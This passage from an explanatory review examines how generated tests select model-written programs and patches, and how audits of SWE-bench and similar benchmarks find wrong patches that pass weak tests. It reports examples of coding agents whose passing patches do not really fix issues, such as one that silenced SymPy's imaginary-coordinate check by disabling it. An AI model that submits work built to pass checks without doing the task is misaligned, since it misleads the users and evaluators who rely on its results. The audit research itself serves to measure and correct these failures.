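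Adding tests improved the results for every number of candidates and pair of models tested. With GPT-4o as the test writer, the gain was 11% for programs by Llama 3 8B and 5% for programs by Llama 3 70B. More tests also made up for a weaker test writer. Gemma 2 27B did much worse than Llama 3.1 70B when each wrote one test per task, but about equally well when each wrote 100. Adding candidates improved the results less reliably, and in one setting it lowered the success rate.

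Ma and colleagues found that extra tests helped most on harder problems, where few candidates were correct. They dropped the problems that no candidate solved and divided the rest into five groups by the share of candidates that were correct. It is difficult for a correct program to outscore many wrong ones with only a few tests, whereas on an easy problem even a random choice is usually right.

Ma and colleagues then built a system that uses a small classifier to predict each problem's difficulty and gives harder problems more tests. It improved results on MBPP+ by at most about half a percentage point over giving every problem the same number of tests. The rule for allocating tests may partly explain the small gain. It uses the probability that at least one of a given number of programs is correct, which measures the value of extra programs rather than extra tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge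 that the rule may not suit this purpose.

The main comparison used 100 programs per task and the same number of model calls for each test-writing method. CodeRM-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Ma and colleagues trained to write tests. The last two columns show the results of selecting the program that passes the most tests.

| Programs by | Benchmark | Random program | CodeT | Tests by Llama 3.1 70B | Tests by CodeRM-8B |
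|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HumanEval+ | 53.6% | 65.3% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | HumanEval+ | 73.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | 83.0% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | LiveCodeBench | 12.0% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | LiveCodeBench | 25.3% | 25.9% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

In the 2022 CodeT experiments, ranking programs only by the number of tests they passed did worse than not selecting at all for the two weaker models. In the present experiments, the same method beat CodeT's combined score. Better test-writing models probably explain part of the reversal, but the test format also differed. The gains on LiveCodeBench were small, even though its problems are harder. Extra tests help on hard problems only if the pool contains a correct program and the test-writing model can work out the right outputs.

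Ma and colleagues plot the gains for up to 100 tests but don't say at what number the gains stop. Judging by their error rates, the gains should level off. Single tests by Llama 3.1 70B wrongly rejected 34.5% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. Combining 100 tests lowered the rate of wrong rejections to 26.0% but raised the rate of wrong acceptances to 17.2%, presumably because a rule that lets correct programs fail a few tests also lets wrong programs fail a few. If the tests erred independently and were usually right about each program, a vote among 100 of them would bring both rates close to zero. Most of the tests are therefore probably wrong about some programs, and adding more tests of the same kind would not correct the result for those programs.

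### An audit of programs that pass their own tests

Some systems ask a model for a program and its tests in one response, and keep the program if it passes those tests. In October 2026, Usami and colleagues tested this practice on two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b. They used two separate groups of 32 HumanEval+ tasks and drew four responses per task, for 128 attempts per model in each group. The system accepted a program if it came with at least three distinct tests of the required function and ran through its own tests without an error. They used the full HumanEval+ suite as the reference.

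| Group and model | Correct before screening | Admitted | Admitted but wrong | Correct but excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen | 119 of 123 (97%) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 43 |
| First, gpt-oss | 113 of 128 (88%) | 100 | 7 (7%) | 20 |
| Second, Qwen | 113 of 126 (90%) | 83 | 4 (5%) | 34 |
| Second, gpt-oss | 112 of 127 (88%) | 107 | 9 (8%) | 14 |

The second column leaves out eight responses with an invalid format. The share of wrong programs among those accepted is low mainly because the models were usually right before screening. Across the four rows, the self-tests accepted 24 of the 47 wrong programs (a false positive rate of 51%), and the screen excluded 111 of the 457 correct ones (a false negative rate of 24%). Passing the screen therefore multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only about 1.5. In the first group, Qwen's accepted programs were slightly less likely to be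 correct than its programs before screening.

It is debatable whether some of the 24 programs are wrong. All four of Qwen's failures in the first group came from a task about the squares of odd numbers. One of these programs and its own test treated 1.0 and 3.0 as integers, but the reference solution did not. In the second group, seven of the 13 failures came from a task that counts sentences beginning with "I". Given the one-letter text "I", the programs counted one sentence and the reference counted none. Other failures were clearer, such as two programs that were too slow for large numbers.

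### Why the screen excluded correct programs

In the first group, the screen excluded 63 correct programs across the two models. Nine had passed their own tests but did not have three tests of the required kind, and 54 had failed their own tests. To check whether the programs caused the failures, Usami and colleagues replaced each of the 54 with the benchmark's reference solution and ran the same tests again. The tests still failed in 53 cases.

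Import errors caused 23 of the 54 failures, all from Qwen. The tests began by importing the function from a separate file, usually called `solution`. The prompt had not specified where the program would be stored, and the system ran the program and its tests as a single script. No file of that name existed, so Python stopped before reaching the tests. When the researchers made the program available under the expected name, 22 of the 23 passed.

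Most of the other failures came from wrong expected outputs. In 28 cases, the reference solution failed one of the tests' assertions. Usami and colleagues checked 127 assertions from these cases and found 34 whose expected output differed from the reference's. Two were harmless rounding differences and three used inputs that the task does not allow, which left 29 genuine disagreements. Two scripts each required the same call to return both "0b1" and "0b10", so no program that behaves consistently could have passed.

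### More admitted programs, same answers

Fixing the imports for all the saved programs raised Qwen's admissions from 80 to 100 in the first group, and all 20 added programs were correct. But when the system returned the first admitted program for each task, it gave 29 correct answers, one wrong answer and no answer on two tasks, both before and after the fix.

The reason is where the 20 programs were. Suppose a task has n admitted programs, of which k are correct, and the system picks one at random. Adding m correct programs raises the chance of a correct answer by

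(k + m)/(n + m) − k/n = m(n − k) / [n(n + m)].

If one of two admitted programs is correct, adding another correct one raises the chance of selecting a correct program from 1/2 to 2/3. If all admitted programs are already correct (k = n), adding another gains nothing, and this was the case for all 20 added programs. On the two unanswered tasks, all five programs the model had written in a valid format were correct but failed their own tests even after the fix.

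In the second group, the fix admitted 14 more correct Qwen programs and one more wrong one. The expected number of correct answers from choosing at random among the admitted programs fell from 29.50 to 29.33. The researchers also tried returning the first admitted program under all 24 orders of the four samples. The fix lost one correct answer in four orders and made no difference in the other 20.

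The self-tests did little to improve the answers overall. Over both groups and both models, returning the first program that compiled would have given 116 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The original screen gave 109 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 10 tasks with no answer. It prevented three wrong answers but lost seven correct ones, so it was worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times the benefit of a correct one. These tasks were easy for both models, and a screen can help more when more of the candidates are wrong.

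### Writing the tests before the code

Like CodeT, CycleGen has a model write tests without seeing the candidate programs. Chen, Hu and colleagues designed it to write the industrial controller programs described above. The model first writes up to six test cases from the task description. The same model then writes five programs in a separate context, without seeing the tests. The system asks for repairs to any program that doesn't compile, then returns the program that passes the most test cases.

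Across eight models and 301 tasks (2,408 model-task pairs), a single program was correct 74.6% of the time. Returning the first of five programs that compiled, after repairs, raised this to 81.7%, and selecting with the generated tests raised it to 83.3%. Selecting with the tests replaced 49 wrong answers with correct ones and 10 correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 1.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4). Writing and using the tests made the models process about 50% more text.

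The pool contained a correct program in at most 86.4% of cases, so the tests achieved about a third of the possible gain. Chen, Hu and colleagues traced 69 of the missed programs to the selection step:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong program passed more test cases than the correct one | 21 |
| The suite did not run properly | 16 |
| The two programs tied | 15 |
| There was no usable suite | 10 |
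| A wrong program passed as many cases but had fewer mismatched outputs | 7 |

In 13 of the 15 ties, both programs gave the same outputs on every test, so correcting the expected outputs could not have separated them, and the tests needed different inputs. In the 28 cases where a wrong program scored higher, at least some of the expected outputs must have been wrong.

With the same tests, going from five candidate programs to eight raised the share of pools containing a correct program from 86.4% to 87.6%, but the system returned four fewer correct programs.

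The experiment shows that tests written in advance can help, but it had no condition in which the model wrote tests after seeing the code. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is still the best evidence that the order matters. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out that writing tests first does not remove misreadings of the task shared by the tests and the code.

### Using another model for the tests

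A different model from the one that wrote the programs might misread different tasks, so its tests could catch mistakes that the first model would repeat. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that skill at writing tests matters more than using a different model. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the programs and the tests, suites of 100 tests rejected 30.6% of correct programs and accepted 20.4% of wrong ones. When the larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the tests, the rates were 26.0% and 17.2%. The rates were lowest, at 22.7% and 16.5%, with tests by CodeRM-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B after extra training on test writing.

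All three test writers are models from the same family, so the comparison is weak evidence about models from different developers. A fair comparison would use two equally skilled test writers, one of which had also written the programs.

### Consistency checks on the tests

Taherkhani and colleagues try to remove invalid tests without a correct program to check them against. In their method, ConVerTest, a model first writes test outlines, each with an input and a function call but no expected output. It then completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most common completion. They report that choosing completions this way raised the share of valid tests by 7% to 19%.

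ConVerTest then runs the tests on several candidate programs that the model has reviewed and revised, and chooses one by CodeT's square-root score. The system uses that program as the reference and discards every test the program fails. With this step included, Taherkhani and colleagues report improvements of up to 39% in validity and 18% in mutation score over their baselines.

Like a vote among programs, the vote among completions fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. The second step has a similar weakness, because if the chosen program is wrong, the system discards the tests that expose its mistake. That step also can't improve the choice of program, which the system has already made.

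Simpler checks can catch some faults with almost no extra work. CycleGen rejects any suite that expects different outputs for identical inputs, a rule that would have caught the two contradictory scripts in the audit by Usami and colleagues. Telling the model how the system will load its program should prevent most of the import errors.

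## Patches to real software that pass the project's tests

Researchers used tests to select patches (sets of edits to an existing program) long before language models wrote code. A typical repair system of the early 2010s took a faulty program and a test suite it partly failed, then tried small edits until one version passed every test. The papers on several of these systems counted every passing patch as a success without checking whether it was correct.

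In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined the passing patches from three systems. Long and Rinard (2016) report in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that only 5 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were correct, along with 4 of RSRepair's 44 and 3 of AE's 27. Most of the passing patches amounted to deleting a feature, which makes the program pass if few other tests use the faulty code. Kali, a system that only deletes code, did at least as well as the others.

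Stronger tests removed these false positives but did not produce more correct patches. With at most two extra tests per defect, the only passing patches GenProg could find were the five correct ones. Another 2015 study, by Smith and colleagues, ran GenProg and RSRepair on small student programs and found that patches that passed the first test suite typically failed a second one.

### Larger searches that returned fewer correct patches

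Long and Rinard then tested what happens when a repair system considers more patches. They ran two systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight large open-source applications. Both systems find statements likely to be at fault, apply standard edits such as adding a condition, and return the first patch that passes the tests. SPR orders the patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a trained model to rank them by how closely they resemble past human fixes.

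They varied how many statements the systems could edit, from 100 to 2,000, and switched two extensions on and off. One extension allowed more complex conditions, and the other allowed more complex replacement expressions. For 24 of the defects, at least one of the resulting search spaces contained a correct patch. The table shows Prophet's results after up to 12 hours per defect, counting only defects with a correct patch in the search space used.

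| Search space | Defects with a correct patch | Correct patch returned | Wrong patch returned | Nothing found in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, complex conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more defects than the smallest one shown, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer, partly because some searches ran out of time. When Prophet could use complex conditions at 200 statements, the number of defects it patched correctly fell from 15 to 11, entirely because of wrong patches. The search space still contained correct patches for the same defects, and none of these searches ran out of time, but on four more defects Prophet found a wrong patch that passed the tests before it reached a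 correct one.

Test strength greatly affected the number of wrong patches. The PHP interpreter had 8,471 tests, and none of the other applications had more than 773. At 200 statements without extensions, Prophet found 285 passing patches for the PHP defects, 18 of them correct. For the other applications, it found 2,564 passing patches, 7 of them correct.

Prophet's ranking helped most where the tests were weak. Long and Rinard calculated how many defects a developer would fix by reading up to ten passing patches for each. Outside PHP, the developer would fix five defects using Prophet's order and about two using random order. For PHP, the numbers were 11 and about 10. PHP is only one application, so differences in its code or defects may explain part of the contrast.

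These results are early evidence that a larger search needs stronger tests. They do not contradict the success formula for repeated sampling, because that formula assumes every candidate comes from the same distribution, and Long and Rinard's larger searches added new kinds of patch. This lowered the share of passing patches that were correct. Raising a language model's temperature or adding patches from a weaker model could have a similar effect.

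### Audits of passing patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench checks a patch with tests from the developers' fix for the issue. At least one of these tests fails before the fix and must pass afterwards. The tests are hidden from coding agents, which let a language model read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 software developers.

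*SWE-Bench+* (2024) was an early audit that relied on reading the patches. Aleithan and colleagues examined passing patches from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged 12.5% of its passing patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. They labelled 55% suspicious in all, but that figure also counts patches for issues that gave away the solution, and a patch copied from the issue may still be correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports their result for the full benchmark as 12.75% incorrect among 251 patches.

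SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the projects' test files on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own patch passed. Removing those patches lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One patch changed how Django, a web framework, encoded session data, but the existing decoding function could not read the new format.

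To find errors that the developers' tests missed, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff.

1. PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards those that give unstable results.

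PatchDiff found that 260 of the agents' 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. A difference does not prove that the agent's patch is wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour that differed. In one undecided case, the issue required only that the plotting library Matplotlib save a figure without an error. After the figure was reloaded, its drawing surface was available with the developers' patch but missing with the agent's.

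Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting only the patches they were sure about. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user turned automatic evaluation off. An agent stopped these false reports by disabling the check in that mode, but SymPy then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Six others fixed only part of the issue, three made unnecessary changes that caused errors, and two contained plain coding mistakes.

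### New tests for the whole leaderboard

Reading patches takes a lot of work and has to be repeated for each new agent. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o to write new tests that anyone can reuse. It looks for suitable places in a project's test files, writes tests there, and reports any case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch give different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference.

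The new tests exposed weak test suites for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The percentage applies only to tasks known to have weak tests, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found errors in the code that reads test results. When a result ran over two lines, the code could treat a comment as the name of the test. Correcting these errors exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections and the new tests together exposed 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite. A benchmark with a strong test suite can therefore still accept a wrong patch if its code misreads the test results.

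*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, used GPT-5 to search more directly for weaknesses in the tests. Its system first adds tests for code that is connected to the developers' patch but that the existing tests do not run. It then writes subtly wrong versions of the patch and, when one passes, writes a test to reject it.

New tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests. The agents' average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. TRAE with a ByteDance model fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the original tests had accepted 44% of TRAE's wrong patches. This false positive rate is similar to GPT-4's 51% on the original HumanEval tests.

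Most of the drop came from the first generated tests, which lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding tests for unexecuted code increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests against wrong versions increased it to 14.6. The larger effect of the tests against wrong versions fits the earlier evidence that mutants can guide a tester to faults that test coverage misses.

Weak tests also occur in harder benchmarks. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in several programming languages, the same method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points. The researchers sampled only tasks for which at least one agent had a passing patch, so the drop does not apply directly to the whole benchmark.

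Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, also started from altered versions of the developers' patches. For 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered version passed the original tests. They kept a new test only if the developers' patch passed it and at least one of those altered versions failed it. The resulting 1,014 tests covered 211 tasks and lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

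One example involves two Django functions. The first replaces special characters in text, and the second later reverses the replacement to process web addresses. The developers changed both functions, but TRAE changed only the first. Its patch passed because the original tests never checked the two together.

The 77% measures gaps in the test suites, not the share of agents' patches that are wrong, because an agent may never make the mistake in an altered version. The audits of actual patches give very different results depending on how the researchers looked for errors.

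| Audit | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+*, reading patches | One agent | 22%, including incomplete fixes |
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff and inspection | The same 877 | About 11%, estimated |
| UTBoost's tests, as applied in *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| *SWE-ABS* tests | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |

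UTBoost's tests rejected 1.0% of the patches, while the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected 19.8% of the same patches. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the new tests are weak, and a high rate may mean that they are too strict.

Changes in ranking should be interpreted with similar care. UTBoost's tests moved 24 of the 30 agents to a different position, but they lowered the average score by only 0.7 points, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98. The agents' original scores were so close that a few patches could change their order. With the SWE-ABS tests, all 30 positions changed and the correlation was 0.82, which is better evidence that false positives affect the comparison between agents.

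### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench Verified also has false negatives. OpenAI created it partly to remove tasks with tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 still found tests that reject correct solutions. Subtracting only the false positives from an agent's score therefore does not give its true success rate.

Adding tests can make false negatives more common. When a model writes tests from the developers' patch, those tests may require the same error message or some other detail that the issue never mentions. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-ABS* and revised them or removed the overly strict checks before calculating the 19.8%. When they left those tasks out instead, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original total. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false negative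 rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an overly strict test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

Even after corrections, it can be unclear whether a test is fair or too strict. In one Django task, the developers converted a database password to text before passing it to another program. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed the original test, which used a text password. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and all 25 fail it. The other program accepts only text, so the failure is real, but the issue as quoted in the paper does not say that users may supply other kinds of password.

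Li and colleagues try to prevent overly strict tests by rewriting the developers' patch in ways that do not change its behaviour. The system discards any new test that fails on the rewritten patch, because such a test depends on how the developers wrote the code. A language model also screens the tests. These checks cannot determine what the software should do when the issue does not specify it.

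### Choosing among several patches

An agent can't use SWE-bench's hidden tests to choose its patch. Systems that generate several patches per issue, such as CodeMonkeys and R2E-Gym, can instead choose using the project's existing tests, tests that a model writes to reproduce the issue, and a model's judgement of the patches.

The existing tests are good at catching damage to other features. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file, the 68 patches that failed broke tests outside the files the developers had changed. Those tests were already in the projects, so an agent could have run them before submitting its patch. But existing tests rarely show whether a patch fixes the issue, because even an empty patch passes every test that passed before.

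A reproduction test should fail on the original software and pass once the issue is fixed. It can reject an empty patch but, like other generated tests, it may be based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. The issue may also contain too little information for the model to work out the right result. A system could use PatchDiff's method to find an input on which two candidate patches behave differently, but it would still have to decide which behaviour is right.

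The same problem arises when a model judges patches. For 51 of the 77 patches, Wang and colleagues could not decide whether the patch was correct, even though they had the developers' patch and a test that showed how the two patches differed. A model choosing among new patches has no developers' patch for comparison. Its scores can still help, as Prophet's ranking did, but in Iyengar's SWE-bench example, rejecting single patches with low scores reduced the share of issues resolved.

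Long and Rinard's results show how much a system can lose at the selection step. At 200 statements without extensions, SPR found a correct patch within 12 hours for 16 defects but placed one first for only 11. Prophet found one for 18 and placed one first for 15. With complex conditions, Prophet found one for 16 and placed one first for 11. Better selection could recover the correct patches that were found but not placed first, without further search.

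Brown and colleagues reported that coding agents solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite issues when given 250 attempts at each. This figure assumes that the hidden tests are used to select the correct patch. It also counts any wrong patches that those tests accept, which may inflate the result more at 250 attempts than at one.

The audits cannot measure that effect because they examine at most one final patch per agent for each issue. They show how often a passing patch is wrong, but not how that share changes as an agent draws more patches. TRAE uses extra computation at run time, according to its published description, and it lost more points in *SWE-ABS* than any other agent in the top five. But the agents also use different models and methods, so the loss may not be due to the number of patches TRAE considered.

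Treating the 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* as a pool of candidates shows roughly how a larger pool affects the chance of including a false positive. An average agent had a wrong patch that passed the project's tests on 14.6% of the tasks, and at least one of the 30 had such a patch on 50.2%. If each agent's false positives had fallen on tasks at random, about 99% of the tasks would have had at least one. The wrong patches were therefore concentrated on particular tasks. A system choosing among the agents' patches would face an average of nearly nine wrong ones on each affected task, and none that the new tests detected on the other half of the tasks.

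This comparison cannot replace drawing 30 patches from one agent. Patches from different agents may vary more, or they may share mistakes because several agents use the same language model. An experiment to measure the effect of N would draw many patches from each agent, keep the selection method fixed and judge the selected patch with stronger tests.

### Model-written commits under inspection

Outside benchmarks, a project may have no test for the bug that a patch is meant to fix. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and smaller versions of Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder to make the changes recorded in 212 small commits from eight open-source projects, written mainly in C. Each model received the source file, the function's name and the original description of the change, and had one attempt at each change. All three models are well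 behind the best current ones.

Chong and colleagues ran the projects' tests where they were available. Two doctoral students then compared every generated patch with the human-written one and traced the code on inputs that triggered the bug or used the new feature. The students agreed on every patch.

The clearest mismatch between test results and reviewers' judgments was in FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. Of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches, 56 were tested and all 56 passed, but the reviewers judged only 10 of the 75 correct. At least 46 of the passing patches (82%) were therefore wrong. Eight of the 75 patches changed nothing. Many commits came without a test for the change they made, so the existing tests could not detect a failed fix.

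The paper's results give a minimum for how many passing patches were wrong across all projects, though the paper does not report the actual number. Within each project, the number of correct passing patches cannot exceed the number of patches the reviewers judged correct, so the number of wrong passing patches is at least the number that passed minus the number judged correct. The table shows the sum of these minimums over the seven projects with tests.

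| Model | Passing patches | Wrong passing patches, at least | Wrong share among accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 69 | 56% |
| Ministral 3 | 84 | 54 | 64% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 34 | 44% |

These shares are much higher than in most of the SWE-bench audits. The models were weaker and had only one attempt, and the tests also differed. Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails until someone changes the relevant behaviour, while many of these commits had none. Most of GPT-4o's wrong passing patches came from FFmpeg and wolfSSL, a security library. In the other five projects, at least 9 of the 51 passing patches (18%) were wrong.

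Other wrong patches made only part of the required change. In libhl, a data structure library, a function failed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o fixed only one of them.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

A project's maintainers can reject a patch that works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would accept each one or request changes. When they requested changes, they also said whether the main reason was that the patch failed at its core task, broke other code or had poor code quality.

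METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, puts the share at one half to two-thirds, depending on the model. daily.dev, a news site for developers, reports that the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review human-written patches and used the results to adjust the comparison.

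Maintainers would not merge half of the patches that passed the tests, but that share is not the false-positive rate. A passing patch is a false positive only if it fails at its task or breaks other code. Maintainers may also have good reason to reject a patch that behaves correctly but is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Counting only those functional rejections could still leave out some wrong patches, because maintainers can miss errors.

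The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and reviewers routinely request changes to human work too. Some of the rejected patches might have needed only a small revision. Those patches create extra work when a system submits its patches to a reviewer. Functional errors matter much more when a system installs passing patches automatically.

Among the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 21 behaved differently from the developers' patch because they made changes beyond the scope of the issue. Some added checks for unusual inputs, which could make the software more reliable or simply add unwanted code. Others caused errors. For example, one Django patch fixed the reported bug but repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate entries in a list. Faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 patches that the researchers were sure were wrong.
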